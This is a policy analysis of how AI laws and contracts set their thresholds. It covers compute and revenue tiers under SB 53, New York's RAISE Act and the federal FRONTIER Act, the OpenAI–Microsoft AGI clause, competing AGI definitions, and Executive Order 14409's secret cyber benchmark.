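The last two cases show that the end of the distillation clause mostly benefited large developers, which distil cheaper versions of their own best models. They no longer have to apply the law to those versions unless the versions themselves pass 10^26 operations. A start-up's distilled model could also have met the original definition of a frontier model, but the start-up would have had no duties until it had spent $100 million on such models, enough for about twenty at the minimum cost.

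New York's law kept some differences from California's. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. They cannot operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

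### Illinois and Michigan

By August 2026, three states had enacted laws requiring frontier safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Illinois joined California and New York with SB 315, which, like New York's law, draws on California's SB 53.

A Michigan bill would define scope by spending instead. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* reports that House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. This resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, but with a much lower figure. It would cover the laboratory without revenue and a developer that reaches the frontier with an efficient model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

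The Reason Foundation, which favours limited regulation, warns that developers would struggle if five or ten more states each wrote their own definition, and suggests that states align theirs. That would be simpler for companies, but every state that copied California's definition would also copy any gaps in it.

### Who is in each tier

Neither tier has a public list of members like the one the EU's AI Act requires for models with systemic risk. To work out who belongs to each, outsiders have to combine estimates of training compute with what they know about revenue.

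| Developer | Evidence on training compute | Revenue above $500 million? | Likely tier in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes, counting affiliates such as the social network X | Large |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 estimated above 10^26, speculatively | Yes | Large |
| OpenAI and Google | No recent figures published | Yes | Very probably large |
| Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B; no figures for its newest models | Yes | Large if any training run is planned to pass 10^26 |
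| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Probably not | Light duties if it passes 10^26 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 for pre-training V4-Pro | Not public | Neither |

The upper tier therefore contains roughly the companies expected to be in it. No developer is publicly known to be in the lower tier. A company enters the lower tier as soon as it begins a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so there could be a company in it that hasn't released anything.

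Universities fall outside these laws mainly because they can't afford enough compute to be covered. The revenue test alone would not exempt them all, since a large private university with hospitals can have revenue far above $500 million a year. New York also explicitly exempts academic research and Empire AI, the state's public research computing consortium. The original RAISE Act exempted any accredited university doing academic research, but the amended act mentions only those in New York State.

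The two states' definitions of a frontier developer leave out developers of derived models. Both states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, but a person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, more than 10^26 operations themselves. If a company releases the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a start-up removes its safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning, the start-up has no duties. In September, the trade associations were still asking California to state that the original developer is not responsible for such modifications either. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care about what others did with its model.

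### California's annual review

The next change may come from the California Department of Technology, whose first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It can propose new definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", changing the criteria as well as the numerical thresholds. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026.

SB 53 directs the department to weigh similar thresholds elsewhere, the views of academics, industry and the open-source community, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check its result. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as the law's purposes allow.

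These factors favour the existing tests over the alternatives. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and anyone can look it up if the company is publicly traded. A developer can also predict its compute, although outsiders find that harder to check. A test of dangerous capabilities does badly on nearly every factor because it can't be run until the model is trained. A test of research spending would cover a rich laboratory with no sales. Such spending is as predictable as revenue but harder to verify, since a private company need not publish it.

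In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The study leaves open the question of which companies the law should cover, and lists it among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It describes SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws. Several people behind the study have ties to the companies concerned. The study discloses that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, has since moved to Anthropic, and that Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has moved to OpenAI.

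If the legislature passed a bill in 2027 to change the definitions, it would normally take effect in January 2028.

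## Artificial general intelligence as a contract term and a moving test, 2018 to 2026

A developer can tell before training whether it will exceed California's compute and revenue thresholds. In 2019 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract that depended on a much less certain event, OpenAI achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI). Unlike general-purpose AI, AGI requires roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks, and nobody has settled which tasks count or which humans to use for comparison. For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI declared that it had AGI.

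### From a mission statement to a licence

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was then purely a non-profit, and the definition explained its mission but gave no one a right or a payment. In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. A typical trigger for this would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details to be agreed case by case.

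The definition gained commercial value in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Their contract became public only in spring 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document uses the Charter's definition almost word for word.

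The 2019 announcement described a more capable system than the contract did, one that masters more fields than any one person could, each to the level of a world expert. An AI that did most office work slightly better than the average employee might have met the contract's definition but fallen far short of the announcement's.

OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the licences and other commercial terms did not cover such a system. Microsoft could therefore have kept using earlier models but would have had no right to the AGI system. OpenAI would have gained from declaring AGI early, because it could then have kept the system or sold it on new terms, while Microsoft would have gained from a delay. But OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and data centres, which gave it a good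 reason not to declare AGI on weak evidence.

### A test of about $100 billion

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, this test was added to the older requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

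This made an early declaration much harder, because OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. But the wording required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have argued that a system met the definition years before it earned the money.

Microsoft gained most from the change. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports from the Musk trial that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns on about $13 billion of investment. The $100 billion figure also included other early investors, but the two amounts are close enough that Microsoft could expect most of its planned return to be in sight before a declaration of AGI could cost it anything.

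Accountants can check a profit, but no one could check whether a system met the Charter's definition. Profit is still a poor measure of general intelligence. A narrow system that designed successful drugs might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do any job might earn very little if five competitors sold the same ability cheaply.

A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. If so, OpenAI had less to gain from an early declaration than the clause suggests. The companies still fought over the clause. OODA Loop, summarising a news report from the negotiations, writes that OpenAI executives including Sam Altman believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. Both sides may have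 been sincere, but neither was a good judge of the question because each side's view of the science matched its commercial interest.

### The expert panel and its removal

The agreement OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025 still allowed it to declare AGI, but required an independent panel of experts to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, OpenAI announced new terms under which its payments no longer depended on AGI (OpenAI, 2026).

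| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever the technology does |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Absent from the announcement |
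| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Through Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | Through any cloud |
| Limit on training compute if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Until OpenAI declared AGI | Absent from the announcement |

The October terms removed Microsoft's largest risk by letting it keep access to OpenAI's models even after AGI. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft seemed at first glance to have won significant concessions. OpenAI got Microsoft's consent to restructure into a more conventional company, which the negotiations had delayed for nearly a year.

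OpenAI still had reason to declare AGI early. It owed Microsoft roughly 20% of its revenue, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and verification would have ended both the revenue share and Azure's exclusivity. Microsoft would have gained from delay except on the private compute threshold in the last row, which would have stopped applying to it once OpenAI declared AGI. The companies set that threshold well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

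The panel made a false or premature declaration of AGI less likely, but under the announced terms it acted only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI and said nothing, for example to avoid regulators' attention, the panel would have had no stated power to start an inquiry.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticised the lack of a clear definition, published criteria or named panel members. It also noted that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and that Nadella had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone for oneself as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The criticism of the secrecy is fair, because outsiders cannot judge the verdict of a panel with no public standard, even if such a panel can protect the two companies from each other.

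In February 2026 the companies stated that their AGI definition and process had not changed. The terms announced in April made payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. That is the natural reading, but the announcement is a summary and does not mention some of the rights that had depended on AGI.

If the panel had verified AGI in January 2027, OpenAI would have stopped accruing new payments under the October terms. Under the April terms, it continues to pay through 2030 unless it reaches the cap first. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the rate is still 20%. In return, OpenAI could immediately sell through other clouds, a freedom that had previously depended on AGI. Microsoft got more predictable income and stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. On the announced terms, neither company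 now gains from an early or late declaration of AGI.

OpenAI also gave the term less prominence elsewhere. Its new principles, published the same week, focus more on the present than the Charter did, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### DeepMind's levels

Researchers have meanwhile tried to define AGI in a way that people could test. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a system performs from how many tasks it can do. A general system is "emerging" if it does most tasks about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. It is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The next two levels require reaching the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the highest,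 superintelligence, requires outperforming everyone.

The comparison group is people who have the relevant skill. A model's English prose is compared with that of literate adults, and its code with that of programmers. This standard is much harder to meet than beating a randomly chosen person at each task.

Morris and colleagues also argue that a definition should depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The definition in OpenAI's Charter does not fit this principle well, because a system produces economic value only when people use it, which laws or customers may prevent. Morris and colleagues place the Charter's definition at the 99th percentile and consider "competent AGI" the best match for most other definitions.

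In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers rated ChatGPT as "emerging" on their scale of AGI levels, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports the same level for systems of about 2024. But the researchers did not fix the list of tasks, so two people could rate the same model differently. In May 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which sets out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. It argues that the lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for policymakers to govern AI well.

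### Ten abilities and one score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test for ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's results on many mental tests vary together. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

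| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

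Both models scored zero for storing memories, meaning neither could reliably keep new information, such as a grocery list, from one session to the next. The definition leaves out physical skills and economic value, so a perfect score would not show that a system could replace a workforce.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed gains nine points even if it can't remember anything, though memory seems far more important to general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also proposes an alternative to simple averaging.

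The score depends heavily on which average is used. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score 0%, because it scored zero on storing memories. If it had scored 10% there, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to about 49%. The ordinary average can therefore hide a severe weakness, though the geometric mean exaggerates a small improvement. The choice doesn't affect which systems reach 100%, but lawmakers who set a lower pass mark would have to choose between the two.

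### How one model can pass and fail

Two of DeepMind's founders use different standards for AGI. Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper on levels, has long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and now calls this "minimal AGI". Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, Hassabis has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

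The difference became a public argument on 6 September 2026, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the claim lacked both evidence and a definition. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business consultancy Forrester, reached Huang's conclusion but used the consultancy's own criteria, published in August 2025.

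| Criterion | GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forrester's first stage: works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision | Passes, in Forrester's judgement |
| DeepMind's competent AGI: matches the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Depends on the list of tasks and on how much weight learning gets |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten abilities | Fails if it keeps nothing it has learned between sessions |
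| Legg's minimal AGI | Not yet, since Legg was still forecasting its arrival in November |
| Hassabis's full range of abilities | Not yet, since Hassabis still expected to wait two to three years in October |

Forrester's own account explains the third row. Astra wrote new software tools while solving unfamiliar games, but it lost what it had learned when the run ended. A model that stores no memories can score at most 90% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. It could still match skilled adults at *most* tasks, which is all the competent level requires. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so nobody could look up Astra's total there.

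In spring 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compared the main definitions of AGI and found that the models of the time met none of them. The models were superhuman at recalling information, but worse than almost everyone at managing a project lasting more than a couple of days. Todd reads OpenAI's definition as requiring an AI to be a better hire than a human for almost any job.

### Whether the goalposts move

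Forrester accuses independent experts of pushing the definition of AGI towards superintelligence whenever a model gets close to meeting it. Its example is Marcus, who helped write the definition based on ten abilities. After Astra's release, he pointed to ten other requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester considers superhuman. OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Within fifteen months of publishing the Charter, it went from defining AGI as outperforming humans at most valuable work to defining it as mastering more fields than any human.

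The usual reply is that people replace a test when a machine passes it without having the ability the test was meant to detect. Language models can pass some versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. According to Morris and colleagues, passing often shows how easily people are fooled. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) agrees that the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI and proposes a new one, partly because the term "AGI" has become hype.

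ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that humans can solve without training. Leading models had scored about 1% before Astra scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's supporting software, which improved the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9%. A sceptic who had called the benchmark a test of general intelligence should take that result seriously. It is still reasonable to reply that Astra forgets what it learns, because Hendrycks and colleagues had required long-term memory eleven months earlier. Requirements that people add after seeing the result deserve more suspicion.

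The tests also differ in whether an ordinary adult would pass. Almost anyone can remember a grocery list overnight, so a test of that still measures human-level ability. Hassabis's test requires deriving general relativity, which hardly anyone could do. A system that failed it might still do nearly everything most people do, so making it a minimum for AGI would raise the standard well above the typical human.

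People can also lower the standard. Forrester published its criteria in advance, which counts in its favour. But its first stage requires competence only within a specific domain, and that removes most of the meaning of "general". Huang sells the hardware these models run on and benefits if customers think AGI is here. Todd worries that calling current systems AGI makes people expect too little from the real thing. If people believe AGI has arrived and life goes on much as before, they may conclude that it was never a big deal.

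### Laws that avoid the term

Legislators have mostly avoided the argument over what counts as AGI by leaving the term out of their definitions and relying on criteria such as compute, capability and revenue. A developer's duties under the laws of the EU, California and New York therefore do not depend on whether its model counts as AGI.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to giving the idea legal force. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test every "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a covered model, even as open source, unless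 they complied. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

The bill also requires the department to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if testing suggests that artificial superintelligence is likely to arise. The bill would not itself nationalise any company or system. It uses a compute threshold to determine which developers have duties, and refers to superintelligence to set out what officials must plan for. If the department wrongly concluded that superintelligence was near, the immediate result would be unnecessary policy options.

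This is a sensible use of a vague term, but the compute threshold weakens it. The testing programme would exclude efficient models below 10^26 operations, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the department might miss evidence from them. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. As Biometric Update describes it, the bill has no revenue test, unlike the state laws, so a well-funded laboratory without sales would have the same duties as Google once it crossed the threshold.

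Since autumn 2026 "super intelligence" has also appeared in official names. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

An imprecise name for a task force does little harm, because the name gives developers no duties. On DeepMind's scale, superintelligence means outperforming every human across most tasks. Washington seems to use the term more loosely, for advanced AI in general. If Congress copied the name into a statute without defining it, a developer could cite the research literature to argue that even the best current model was outside the law.

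### What a statutory trigger would need

A law that attached duties to AGI would first have to specify the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark. Requiring human-level ability in every task would exempt some models because of weaknesses that do not make them less dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give rhythm 1% of the total score, so a model with full marks for everything except rhythm would stop at 99% and not count as AGI. Legislators could solve that problem by lowering the pass mark, but they would then need to set minimum scores for the abilities they considered essential.

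The law would also have to specify what evaluators test. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model with different supporting software. With a pass mark of 80%, the model would fail in one configuration and pass in the other. Since customers can add such software themselves, regulators would have good reason to test the best configuration they could find. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a related gap in the ten-ability definition, which does not specify whether performing well when prompted by a person is enough. A law aimed at autonomous systems would have to specify this.

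*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats who adapts, who weights and who certifies a test as separate questions. The company that could declare AGI under the OpenAI contract had a financial reason to do so early, but it would have a reason to wait under a law that imposed duties. A regulator would therefore need the power to begin an assessment without the developer's consent, and to assess systems the company uses only internally. Revisions to the test should be public and apply only to future assessments, so that neither side could change the standard after seeing a result.

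Some financial contracts avoid arguments over definitions by depending on an event that outsiders can observe. A catastrophe bond, for example, may pay out when instruments record an earthquake above a stated magnitude. The October 2025 contract gained some of this certainty by ending Microsoft's research rights in 2030 if nobody had verified AGI before then. A statute could similarly impose a duty that begins when the regulator certifies AGI or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

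Even a well-designed trigger based on testing would come late, because evaluators can test only systems that exist. A trigger based on a forecast could apply sooner, as in the Charter's promise to help a rival with a better-than-even chance of success. But forecasters disagree, partly because they are predicting different things. In November 2026, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%. In spring 2026, Todd had put the chance of AI that could automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%.

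Todd would prefer to replace the term AGI with more specific abilities, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work for the same cost as a skilled human. These are easier to turn into legal tests. A legislature worried about runaway progress could require extra security for any system that can do the work of a leading laboratory's research staff, even if the system could not follow a film or recognise a tune.

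## How Washington defined the frontier in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government began to define advanced AI by its skill at attacking and defending computer systems. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created the category "covered frontier model" for models with advanced cyber capabilities, but the threshold is secret. Seven weeks later, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses a public threshold of 10^26 operations and would override many state rules for frontier developers.

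### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cybersecurity skills also made it dangerous in the hands of hackers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, describes the order as a response to Mythos.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well a model performs in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then determines whether a model's results make it a covered frontier model.

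The same departments had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The two sides then choose those partners together, so that organisations such as utilities can strengthen their defences early.

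The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, even if the public gets it later. If a company gave the government access on 1 March, its partners might start using the model on 31 March. The order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 had published its thresholds and required companies to report. Trump's order keeps its threshold secret and requires nothing of developers.

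Because the criterion is capability, the NSA could designate a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold in state laws, if the model could break into a bank's network. But the criterion covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Center for American Progress describes covered frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, but the order contains no such requirement.

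### A framework that few people have seen

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

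It previewed the framework that month to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to the news outlet Semafor, as cited in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest AI companies while everyone else has to guess. The complaint is reasonable even though taking part is voluntary, because a company that has read the framework can prepare for the tests and plan its release dates around them.

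Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the records and sued federal agencies to get them. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had redacted nearly everything of substance.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There has been no public sign of its release since.

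Meanwhile the administration has started a second effort, Trump's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. It began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force is supposed to carry out an "Accord on Super Intelligence" between the White House and six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, adds that its head may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. If the six companies controlled such an organisation, they could write standards that their smaller competitors would later have to meet.

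### Voluntary framework or licence

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the controls as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to the Center for American Progress, they ended all public access to the model in practice.

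On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, predicted this. The writer's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto licensing regime and argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only". It worries that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner wrote both that article and the October one, so they are not independent assessments.

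The administration says that developers cooperate by choice and that the order forbids nothing. Just Security, an online law journal, partly supports this, pointing out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without an existing statutory power or a new law. It expects that courts would quickly stop an attempt. But export controls have a separate basis in statute, so the government can still restrict the model of a developer that lawfully declines to join the framework.

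There is strong evidence that the government influenced when these models reached the public, because OpenAI confirmed it in its own announcement. This evidence does not show that every developer now needs permission. Both interventions happened before the framework was finished, so little can be learned from them about how it works today. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

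The arrangement has some disadvantages for the developer that an ordinary licence would not. A licensing law normally sets public conditions and deadlines and allows appeals. The June order contains no appeal procedure and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

### What a developer can know about a secret threshold

A developer can't calculate whether a model will exceed a secret threshold for hacking ability. The developer can ask the government, and officials may share their assessments "as appropriate". Any answer would apply only to that model, and the order does not require officials to announce changes to the threshold.

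Developers can also compare their models with Mythos on public cybersecurity tests, and a company whose model matches it should expect the government to take an interest. Two interventions offer little guidance for somewhat weaker models. IAPS, an AI policy research institute, listed the question of which models qualify among the most consequential that the order left open.

Keeping the tests themselves secret makes it harder to train a model to fail them and keeps foreign governments from learning which abilities American officials fear most. These reasons for secrecy apply less strongly to the rule for deciding which models to test. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen. Officials could announce, for instance, that they want to examine any model above a certain score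 on a public benchmark. Developers would then know whether to expect a review, but not whether their models would pass.

### Open weights under the order

The order does not mention open weights, and its steps suit companies that control access to their models. A developer that plans to publish weights could still follow those steps by hosting the model on its own servers, first for the government and then for the partners. But after publication, nobody could withdraw the model as Anthropic withdrew Fable. Officials therefore have more reason to delay an open release than a closed one, but the order has no criteria for when a delay is justified.

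Suppose a developer publishes a model below the threshold and someone else fine-tunes it on hacking exercises until it crosses the threshold. The order also does not specify which of them should contact the government. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which publish many of the most capable open models, have little reason to give the NSA early access, so the framework may affect American open-weight developers but not their main competitors.

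### A bill with a public threshold

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

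As in California and New York, the bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The bill measures company size differently from the state laws. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places a developer in a higher tier only if it meets two financial tests. Both cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

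| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Duty | Lowest tier that has it |
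|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Frontier developer |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large |
| Pay for an independent audit every year and publish a redacted version | Large |
| Register with the government, which publishes a list of registered developers | Large |
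| Report on risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Large |
| Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether the precautions are good enough | Very large |

These duties go further than SB 53's, which leave the choice of methods to the company. Under the federal bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. At very large developers, the outside organisation would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day would apply to all three tiers.

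### Two laboratories with the same spending

Two hypothetical laboratories have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent $3 billion on AI development over three years. One earned $200 million in total in that time and the other earned $20 million. The table also includes an established software company that does less AI development.

| Developer | AI spending over three years | Revenue | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
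|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with some sales | $3 billion | $200 million over three years | Not large | Large |
| Laboratory with few sales | $3 billion | $20 million over three years | Not large | Not large |
| Software company | $800 million | $600 million in the last calendar year | Large | Not large |

The laboratory with some sales is large under the federal bill because it meets both the $50 million and the $1 billion tests. It is not large under California's SB 53, which requires more than $500 million in revenue in a single year. The federal bill would therefore make it publish a framework and pay for annual audits, neither of which SB 53 requires of it.

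The laboratory with few sales falls $30 million short of the federal revenue test, although it spent three times the required amount. It would publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents but would not need a framework or an audit. Safe Superintelligence could be in this position if it trained a large enough model.

The revenue test is hard to justify here. It cannot protect small companies, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not small, and having few customers does not make a developer's model safer. A laboratory that used its best model only to speed up its own research might sell nothing and would then escape the duty to report on internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of more than $1 billion in yearly spending would have covered both laboratories at some point, unless they had spread their spending perfectly evenly.

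The low figure limits the problem. Under the bill, a developer's tier is recalculated every month, so if the laboratory with few sales earned another $40 million from one contract, it would be classed as large at the start of the next month. If this happened after the law's first year, the laboratory would have 90 days to comply with most of its new duties.

The software company, by contrast, counts as large in California because of its revenue, but it has spent less than $1 billion on AI. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $110 million, so the company could train several frontier models and still avoid the federal framework requirement.

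### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. It would also require the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, while accounting for better algorithms. The ban on lowering thresholds conflicts with this requirement, because better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

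If algorithms keep improving at the rates Epoch AI estimates, developers in two years would need between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 operations to match a model that needs 10^26 today. If these later models proved dangerous, the Under Secretary could not add them to the category, and Congress would have to pass another law.

The restriction does give developers certainty, because an agency cannot start regulating a company below the threshold as a frontier developer without a vote in Congress. California trade associations raised a similar concern when they opposed letting the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer". But a power to raise or lower thresholds would also give companies time to prepare if changes required public notice and a delay. The bill already requires 180 days' notice before an increase takes effect.

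### Publishing weights as a modification

The bill has no open-source exemption. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the change is significant and requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would write detailed criteria for this within 180 days of enactment.

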